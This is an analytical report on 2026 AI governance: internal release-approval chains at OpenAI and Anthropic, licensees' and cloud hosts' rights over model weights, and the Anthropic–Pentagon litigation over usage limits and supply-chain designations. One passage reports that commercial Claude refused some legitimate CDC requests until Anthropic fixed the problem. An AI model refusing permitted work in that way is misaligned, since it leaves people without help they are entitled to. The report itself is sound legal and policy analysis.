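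The memorandum requires OpenAI to report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The coalition wants OpenAI to use the first report to explain the definition and to state when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI had not published the report by September, when it still had several weeks left to do so.

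Critics also object to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework, deals mainly with external deployment, and doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That reasonably answers the charge that OpenAI has abandoned those practices. But keeping them outside the legal framework makes them easier to drop, because California's penalties under SB 53 apply to breaches of the legal framework.

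### Anthropic's approval chain

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, normally make the final decision. Internal experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

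The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its special shares let it elect a majority of the company's directors, who supervise the chief executive. The Trust can therefore influence a release through its choice of directors, but this is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic first allowed for this argument when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the world may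 be less safe.

The argument has some force, but any developer in a race could use it to justify almost any release, so requiring two more approvals is a sensible check. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the board and Trust would review, may also determine whether they get a vote. The policy doesn't define a "major role", and the officer makes the "judgment calls" on how to interpret the policy.

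Timing also limits the check. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on models it has already deployed every three to six months, not with each new release. When it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must publish a separate risk analysis, but the rule requiring a vote by the board and Trust mentions only Risk Reports. For a release between reports, the clearest safeguard is the officer's duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

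Anthropic's employees can object to a release but can't block it. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. The board receives quarterly updates on these complaints. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. If the board agreed, Anthropic could therefore change a rule that blocked a release and go ahead the same day. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some gave the Trust more influence. For example, the April changes allowed the Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports (Anthropic, 2026).

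Stopping work requires fewer approvals. In another April change, Anthropic made clear that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The extra vote by the board and Trust applies to decisions to move forward, so under the policy management could order this delay without it.

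OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger legal authority over a release than Anthropic's Trust does. The committee's power to halt a model is in an agreement with a state, and OpenAI can't change that agreement alone. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and the policy gives the Trust no general right to stop a particular model. But Anthropic has published its approval procedure in much more detail, so its employees and the public are more likely to notice if the company doesn't follow it.

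### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large US developers leave releases to their ordinary management. All of them have boards that can overrule an executive, but none has publicly described an independent body with a right to halt a model. A promise to benefit humanity doesn't necessarily change this. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes such promises from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's directors must take theirs into account because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation. Google DeepMind's comes from a page on its website, and its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation.

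The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on the companies' 2025 safety frameworks, which they revise often. xAI now operates as SpaceXAI and has publicly traded stock, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Does the rule bind in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company's board; the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | The committee's powers rest on a contract and an agreement with California; the advisory group's role is company policy |
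| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the Trust in marginal-risk cases, or by replacing directors | The approval chain is voluntary policy; the Trust's right to elect directors is legally binding |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils, which approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | Alphabet's executives and board | Voluntary policy |
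| Meta | A leadership team, after review by research and product staff | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the board | Voluntary policy |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive and the board | Voluntary policy |
| xAI | No single named body; "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Elon Musk and the board | Voluntary policy |

"Voluntary" here means the company chose the approval procedure and can change it. California can still seek penalties under SB 53 if a large developer fails to follow the safety framework it published under that law.

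Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet. Directors could legally block a release that these stockholders wanted, but the stockholders could then replace them with directors who would allow it.

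## What investors, cloud hosts and licensees may do with the weights

If a developer has given another company its own right to use a model's weights, that company may be able to deploy the model even when the developer holds it back. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Other contracts give a company a practical way to stop a model without any right to use it. Amazon, for example, owns many of the machines that train and run Anthropic's Claude models.

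A licensee needs both permission to use a model and a copy of its weights. If Microsoft had a licence to a model but not the weights, it would have to get them from OpenAI, if necessary by suing. A cloud firm that only stores the weights can't lawfully offer the model to anyone, although it can switch off the servers.

### What Microsoft received in October 2025

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019, and the two companies rewrote their agreement when OpenAI restructured. According to OpenAI's summary of the new terms (2025), Microsoft's rights to "both models and products" run through 2032 and cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined point at which AI could do most valuable work at least as well as people.

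Reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and its agreement with Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration.

Under the agreement's separate terms for research, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models last through 2030 or until the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. The agreement does not class model weights, model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models as research, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". Lockwood, whose online notes summarise the deal, found it unclear whether Microsoft has rights to both categories on different terms. The most natural reading is that it does, which would presumably give Microsoft rights to the weights through 2032.

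Microsoft's rights to a model that OpenAI never releases are less clear. The summary classifies "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, but it excludes weights from research. If OpenAI planned to launch a model and then held it back, the companies could disagree about its category. Microsoft has some claim to the model under either category until its research rights end. After that, its claim could depend on the classification.

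The October terms also gave Microsoft some power to block deployments. OpenAI had to keep its API products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, except when serving US national security customers. OpenAI could publish the weights of models that "meet requisite capability criteria", but the summary doesn't list the criteria. They probably set an upper capability limit, since a free download of OpenAI's best model would have made an exclusive licence nearly worthless. Microsoft could therefore have had grounds to object to an open-weight release that everyone inside OpenAI had approved.

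Microsoft may also use OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI itself. Until OpenAI declares AGI, limits on computing power apply to the resulting models, but OpenAI described those limits as far above the scale of the leading models of 2025.

### What changed in April 2026

On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same summary of an amendment to their agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft has therefore lost its main ground for stopping other clouds from offering the models. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon and Google before the amendment, and that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but had not taken legal action.

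OpenAI's products will still launch first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. If Microsoft could support a new product but refused, it would then hold up the launch on every cloud. Foley reads the clause as "unable or unwilling", which makes more commercial sense and gives Microsoft no veto.

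The panel now has less to decide. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* reports that the amendment removed a clause that would have let OpenAI stop paying once it reached AGI. Exclusivity has also ended, so the panel's main remaining role would be to end Microsoft's research rights early. The April summary mentions neither the panel nor those rights. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so the panel, the research rights and the criteria for open-weight releases may all remain in force.

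### If OpenAI's nonprofit halts a release, is Microsoft bound?

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt a release. Microsoft is not a party to the memorandum with California that describes this power, so it would have to obey a halt only if its own agreement with OpenAI required it to. Neither summary of that agreement mentions such a term.

The published terms establish that Microsoft has a licence, how long it lasts and that, at least as of October 2025, its rights extended to weights. They do not specify when OpenAI must hand over a new model, or whether Microsoft may offer it to the public before OpenAI does.

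Suppose Microsoft had wanted to offer GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI held back in September. If OpenAI alone had the weights, it could have refused to send them. Microsoft could then have sued for breach of contract, and a court could have awarded damages or, less commonly, ordered OpenAI to hand over the weights. A company can't usually excuse a breach by citing a decision by one of its own committees, so OpenAI would have needed a clause that let it withhold a model for safety reasons. But if Microsoft already had a copy that it was free to use, OpenAI would have had to ask a court to stop Microsoft from offering the model.

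OpenAI's best argument would come from the October summary, under which Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could argue that earlier models carry no such condition. OpenAI could answer that a short public summary doesn't list every condition. Neither company has publicly explained who decides which guardrails are appropriate, and the phrase doesn't appear in the April summary.

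The published terms do not clearly bind Microsoft to respect a halt. It would still have good reasons to do so, because it is a major shareholder in OpenAI, it could be liable for harm caused by a service it ran, and its own executives would have to approve the release. But a halt directed at one OpenAI model would not obviously cover a different model that Microsoft trained using OpenAI's methods.

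As a supplier, Microsoft can also put pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI has told investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

### Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Anthropic rents machines from the large cloud companies to train and run its models, and it also lets those companies sell Claude to their own customers. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

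Amazon customers can use Claude through Bedrock, which carries models from many developers, or through Claude Platform on AWS, which lets them use Anthropic's own developer platform with their existing Amazon accounts. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS and could shut it down to withdraw a model, but it would need Amazon to remove the copy on Bedrock.

Amazon's duty to comply would depend on its contract with Anthropic. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its application for a stock market listing in October. The inventory in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) includes financing agreements with Amazon and Google but no contract for reselling Claude. The exhibits therefore don't show how quickly Amazon would have to act.

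A host can also stop a model that its developer wants to keep running. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer that breaks their acceptable-use rules, endangers their systems, exposes them to liability or doesn't pay. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because of users' posts encouraging violence. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued, and Parler was offline for about a month. A customer as large as Anthropic can negotiate better terms. Anthropic also uses several clouds, so losing one would not necessarily take Claude offline everywhere.

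Anthropic has less freedom to leave. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion in total. These commitments don't forbid Anthropic from withdrawing a dangerous model, but doing so would cut its revenue without reducing what it owes. Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so they would also lose revenue by withholding it.

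Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, which has a competing AI business, is easier to end. SpaceX supplies computing power for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. SpaceX could therefore withdraw its machines without accusing Anthropic of breaking any rule.

A cloud company can disadvantage a model without suspending it. Anthropic has warned investors that cloud companies could favour their own models. It also acknowledged that relying on so few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported. A host can also have influence outside its contracts. Amazon reportedly played a part in the June 2026 export order against two Claude models.

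### What minority investors can veto

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic without getting voting rights. Mint reports that Amazon can own at most 12% of the company and has no board seat or non-voting board observer. Google had the same restrictions in 2025, except that its ownership limit was 15%, according to court filings described in DatacenterDynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

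Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote "except as otherwise required by law". Delaware law, for example, gives a class of shares a vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's rights in particular, but not on whether to release a model. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert into voting shares, so the buyer would have a vote that Amazon lacked.

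Control of a company usually means the power to choose its directors, which a large stake doesn't guarantee. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025, slightly more than the nonprofit did, but only the nonprofit can appoint the directors.

Minority investors often negotiate consent rights instead, which require the company to get their agreement before it takes certain listed steps, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. If the company ignores this right, an investor can ask a court to block the step. The investor can't use the right to dismiss the chief executive or order the release of a model.

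A developer could agree to put model releases on the list of actions that need investors' approval. The 2024 change to Delaware law that supports the OpenAI committee's approval right would probably support an investor's too. The documents to check for such a veto are the investors' rights agreement and any stockholders' agreement. Rijo found that Anthropic had filed one of each.

Investors can also attach conditions to money they have not yet paid. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published agreement. A long safety halt could make Anthropic miss such a target. That risk puts some pressure on management to keep selling, but Anthropic could probably withstand it. The company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3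 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Clauses to look for

Four parts of a licence or hosting contract do most to determine who can deploy a model and who can stop it.

1. Who may hold a copy. Check whether the other company receives the weights or only hosted access, and whether it may pass them to subsidiaries and contractors. The definition of "model" should make clear whether it includes unfinished versions and models that the licensee makes by further training. The delivery date also matters. If the developer must hand over the weights when training ends, the licensee may have them before any safety committee has met.

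2. When the holder must delete or disable the copy. Typical triggers are the end of the contract, a breach or a security incident. A clause that ends the licence without requiring deletion leaves a working model on someone else's servers. For a service like Bedrock, where the developer can't reach the copy, the clause needs a deadline and a way to confirm that the host has removed the model.

3. Whether a safety halt binds the licensee. The contract should name the person or body whose decision counts, since "the developer" might mean the chief executive and not an independent committee. It should also cover models already delivered. If it doesn't excuse the developer from its delivery duties during a halt, the developer may have to pay damages for being careful.

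4. What survives a change of control. A developer may trust its licensee but not the company that later buys it. A ban on transferring the licence may not be enough. In *Meso Scale v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a merger did not breach a clause against assignment, because the acquired company survived as the buyer's subsidiary. A developer that wants its weights back after such a deal needs a clause that expressly covers a change in who owns the licensee.

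## Whether a government customer can set the terms of use

A government can refuse to buy an AI model unless the seller accepts its terms, and the seller can refuse to sell on those terms. In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic each did so. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then barred its other contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for it. Anthropic challenged the ban in two federal courts, which reached opposite results under different statutes.

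### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

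That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

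Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

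Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was narrower than his announcement and covered only Anthropic's role as a supplier to the department, not all its dealings with military contractors. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Negotiations had not quite ended, however. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

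### Should the seller have a say?

The department's case rests on democratic control of the military. Voters choose the president, and Congress sets the limits of military action. In its view, a company that forbids a lawful operation gains unelected influence over national defence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

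The department also had a practical worry that a model might fail it during an operation. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. Thayer (2026) made a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

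Anthropic said it had never tried to approve or reject particular operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported that Amodei described the two exceptions as concerning "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered Claude not reliable enough for them. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing laws before AI could assemble so much information about individual Americans. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

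The democratic argument is strongest against a seller that interferes after the military has come to rely on its product. It is weaker against one that states its limits before signing, because the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His position would have been stronger if Claude had been the only model able to do an essential job.

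"Lawful" is also an uncertain limit, because the executive branch usually decides first what the law allows, and a court might never review that decision if the programme is classified. A contractual ban gives the public some protection if the law is out of date or officials interpret it too loosely. But this protection is fragile, because the company can give up the ban in a later negotiation, and a competitor can win the contract by not asking for one.

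### The two supply chain statutes

The department relied on two procurement laws that let it exclude a supplier on security grounds. One is section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in response to fears of attacks on military computer systems. The other is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The difference in their wording largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

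| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such an order |
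| Result | The court set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | A panel upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws give the department a power to block only within the government's own supply chain. To use it, the secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither law gives the department ownership of a model or the right to make its developer change it.

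### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that section 3252 deals with covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage, even if officials find it difficult to work with. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

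Lin also found that the department had ignored safeguards in the law. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond before agencies began cutting ties, which violated its right to due process.

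On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael wrote in his memo explaining the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought this was direct evidence of the government's motive.

The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin also found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully when they stopped using Claude on Trump's instructions. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not order anyone to buy from Anthropic. Hegseth's department remained free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts by ordinary lawful means.

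### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

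In September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" in section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this a way of manipulating how the product works, even though it accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions".

Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for models already on government systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in each one. The court also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude. It found any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic later had a chance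 to respond and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

The majority saw no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's speech. It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it contracts, and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this reasoning.

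Timing alone can't settle that question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the department's demand. Michael's memo is better evidence. It lists both the contract terms and Anthropic's conduct in the press as sources of the risk, which makes it hard to accept that speech played no part. The refusal would still have given the department a good reason to stop buying Claude. It is much less certain that the department would also have excluded Anthropic from other companies' contracts if Anthropic had refused quietly.

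Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the speech claim. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could cover ordinary software companies too. For example, a company that can cut off a customer for not paying can "deny" the government its product.

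### Where the litigation stands

The designation under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court denies a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

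Lin's August judgment covers the section 3252 designation and the wider government boycott, so it leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place. The government had appealed her temporary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Some security officials evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology. Lin cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model.

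The ban applies to contractors through a standard federal clause, FAR 52.204-30, which forbids them to use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers a product used across the whole company, such as a payroll tool that runs on Claude. The National Law Review predicts that some contractors will avoid the problem by dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic could therefore lose business that the department has no power to forbid.

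### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified work. The extracts of the agreement that OpenAI published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, a principle Anthropic had rejected, and add limits that refer mainly to existing law and policy.

OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed it. Department policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI said its contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so that a later, looser policy would not weaken the limit.

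The original surveillance terms were also tied to existing law. Critics objected that US agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers and could then analyse it with an AI model. OpenAI and the department amended the agreement in early March. The new terms bar the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and expressly cover tracking people with purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further contract change before using its models under the agreement.

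The amendment brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about data that an agency collects by accident. Their positions on weapons still differed. OpenAI's supporters could reasonably say that it had obtained meaningful limits and kept a working relationship with the department. OpenAI also negotiated practical controls, including keeping its models in the cloud, running its own safety software and involving security-cleared employees. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the promised safety layer as "safety theater".

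### What a limit is worth on a classified system

Anthropic could not see whether the department was obeying its usage policy. Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" for military work, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. Claude Gov's monitoring software assigned risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores or the requests, and the software couldn't intervene.

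People inside the department or its contractors are therefore the most likely to discover a breach. Inspectors general and congressional committees might also investigate one. A developer may learn of a questionable use only by chance or through a business partner. The D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

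Anthropic also couldn't shut down or replace Claude once it was running on the department's systems. Only the department and the companies operating those systems could do that. Anthropic could train the next version differently, or decline to supply it if its contracts allowed. But the department and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, so they had a chance to catch unwanted changes.

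Training gives a developer more control than a contract does, because a trained refusal works even if nobody at the company is watching. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. But the D.C. Circuit classed such built-in refusals as manipulation under section 4713. OpenAI's safety software could raise a similar issue. The more a developer can do to enforce its limits, the more easily the department can describe it as a supply chain risk.

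If the government did break a usage limit, the seller's legal remedies would be weak:

- **Who can sue:** Anthropic's policy bound the platform companies through which the department used Claude. A subcontractor generally can't sue the government over a contract held by someone else, so Anthropic might have to bring its claim against its own business partner.
- **What a court can order:** A company with a direct federal contract can usually claim money for a breach, but the courts and boards that hear these claims rarely order the government to stop doing something. It would also be hard to prove how much money a developer lost because an agency used its model for surveillance. Copyright and patent owners face a similar restriction, since federal law limits them to compensation when the government infringes their rights.
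- **Whether the case can go ahead:** The government can withhold state secrets from a lawsuit. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before suing because the courts couldn't examine the secret evidence.
- **Whether the seller can stop work:** Federal contracts commonly require a company to keep performing during a dispute. A developer that withdrew its model in protest could therefore be in breach itself. The government, on the other hand, can usually end a contract for its own convenience by paying for work done and the costs of stopping, without paying for lost future profits.

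A seller that cares about a limit on how its model is used should negotiate for access to usage records, an independent reviewer of those records, and an express right to suspend service. The department may refuse those terms, but without them the seller mostly has to trust the department to observe the limit.

### Could the Defense Production Act compel a developer?

The supply chain laws let the department stop using a model. Its best legal argument for forcing a developer to provide one would come from the Defense Production Act. Congress grants most of the Act's powers for limited periods and has repeatedly renewed them, so an official would first have to check that the relevant power was in force.

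Under the Act's priority power, the government can place a "rated order", which a company must generally accept and fill before its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The Act protects a company from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract. In 2020, during the Covid pandemic, Trump used this power to direct that General Motors accept government orders for ventilators.

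The allocation power lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. The government might use it to reserve data centre capacity for military models. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market.

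The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to require developers to report on very large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials can learn from such reports that a dangerous model exists, but the power to demand information doesn't allow them to use the model or stop its release.

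A rated order for Claude Gov would have been relatively easy to defend, since Anthropic was already supplying that model to the department. An order for the weights of a model offered only through hosted access would be harder to defend. The Commerce Department's rules allow a company to reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it sells a model's answers, not copies of the model. The government could reply that the Act applies to anyone the president finds "capable" of performing the contract.

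To remove a contractual safeguard, the government would need to override the seller's terms. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could answer that Anthropic had already negotiated special terms for military customers, so the policy was not fixed.

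If the safeguard is part of the model's training, the government would be asking the developer to make a different product. The General Motors order shows that the government can push a company into unfamiliar work, but GM was already preparing to make ventilators with a specialist manufacturer. Ordering engineers to retrain a model to do something their company considers dangerous would go much further. A court could decide that the power to have government orders filled first doesn't extend to making a company redesign its product.

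Developers could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making them express views they reject, although courts have not settled how far training a model counts as speech. If the government took secret weights, the Fifth Amendment could require it to compensate the developer. Judges may also expect clear authority from Congress before they accept a new power of great economic and political importance. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War without such authority, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). The Defense Production Act would give a president a stronger legal basis than Truman had, so the dispute would be about how much the Act authorizes.

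Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February, but the administration apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security only days before the department declared it a danger.

### "Any lawful use" as a standard term

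Hegseth's January memo makes the Anthropic dispute relevant to every company that sells AI to the department. A developer can still refuse an "any lawful use" clause, but it may lose the contract, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it also has to consider the risk of exclusion from other contractors' military work.

Civilian agencies could adopt similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing agreements for much of the federal government, proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the contractor's discretionary policies.

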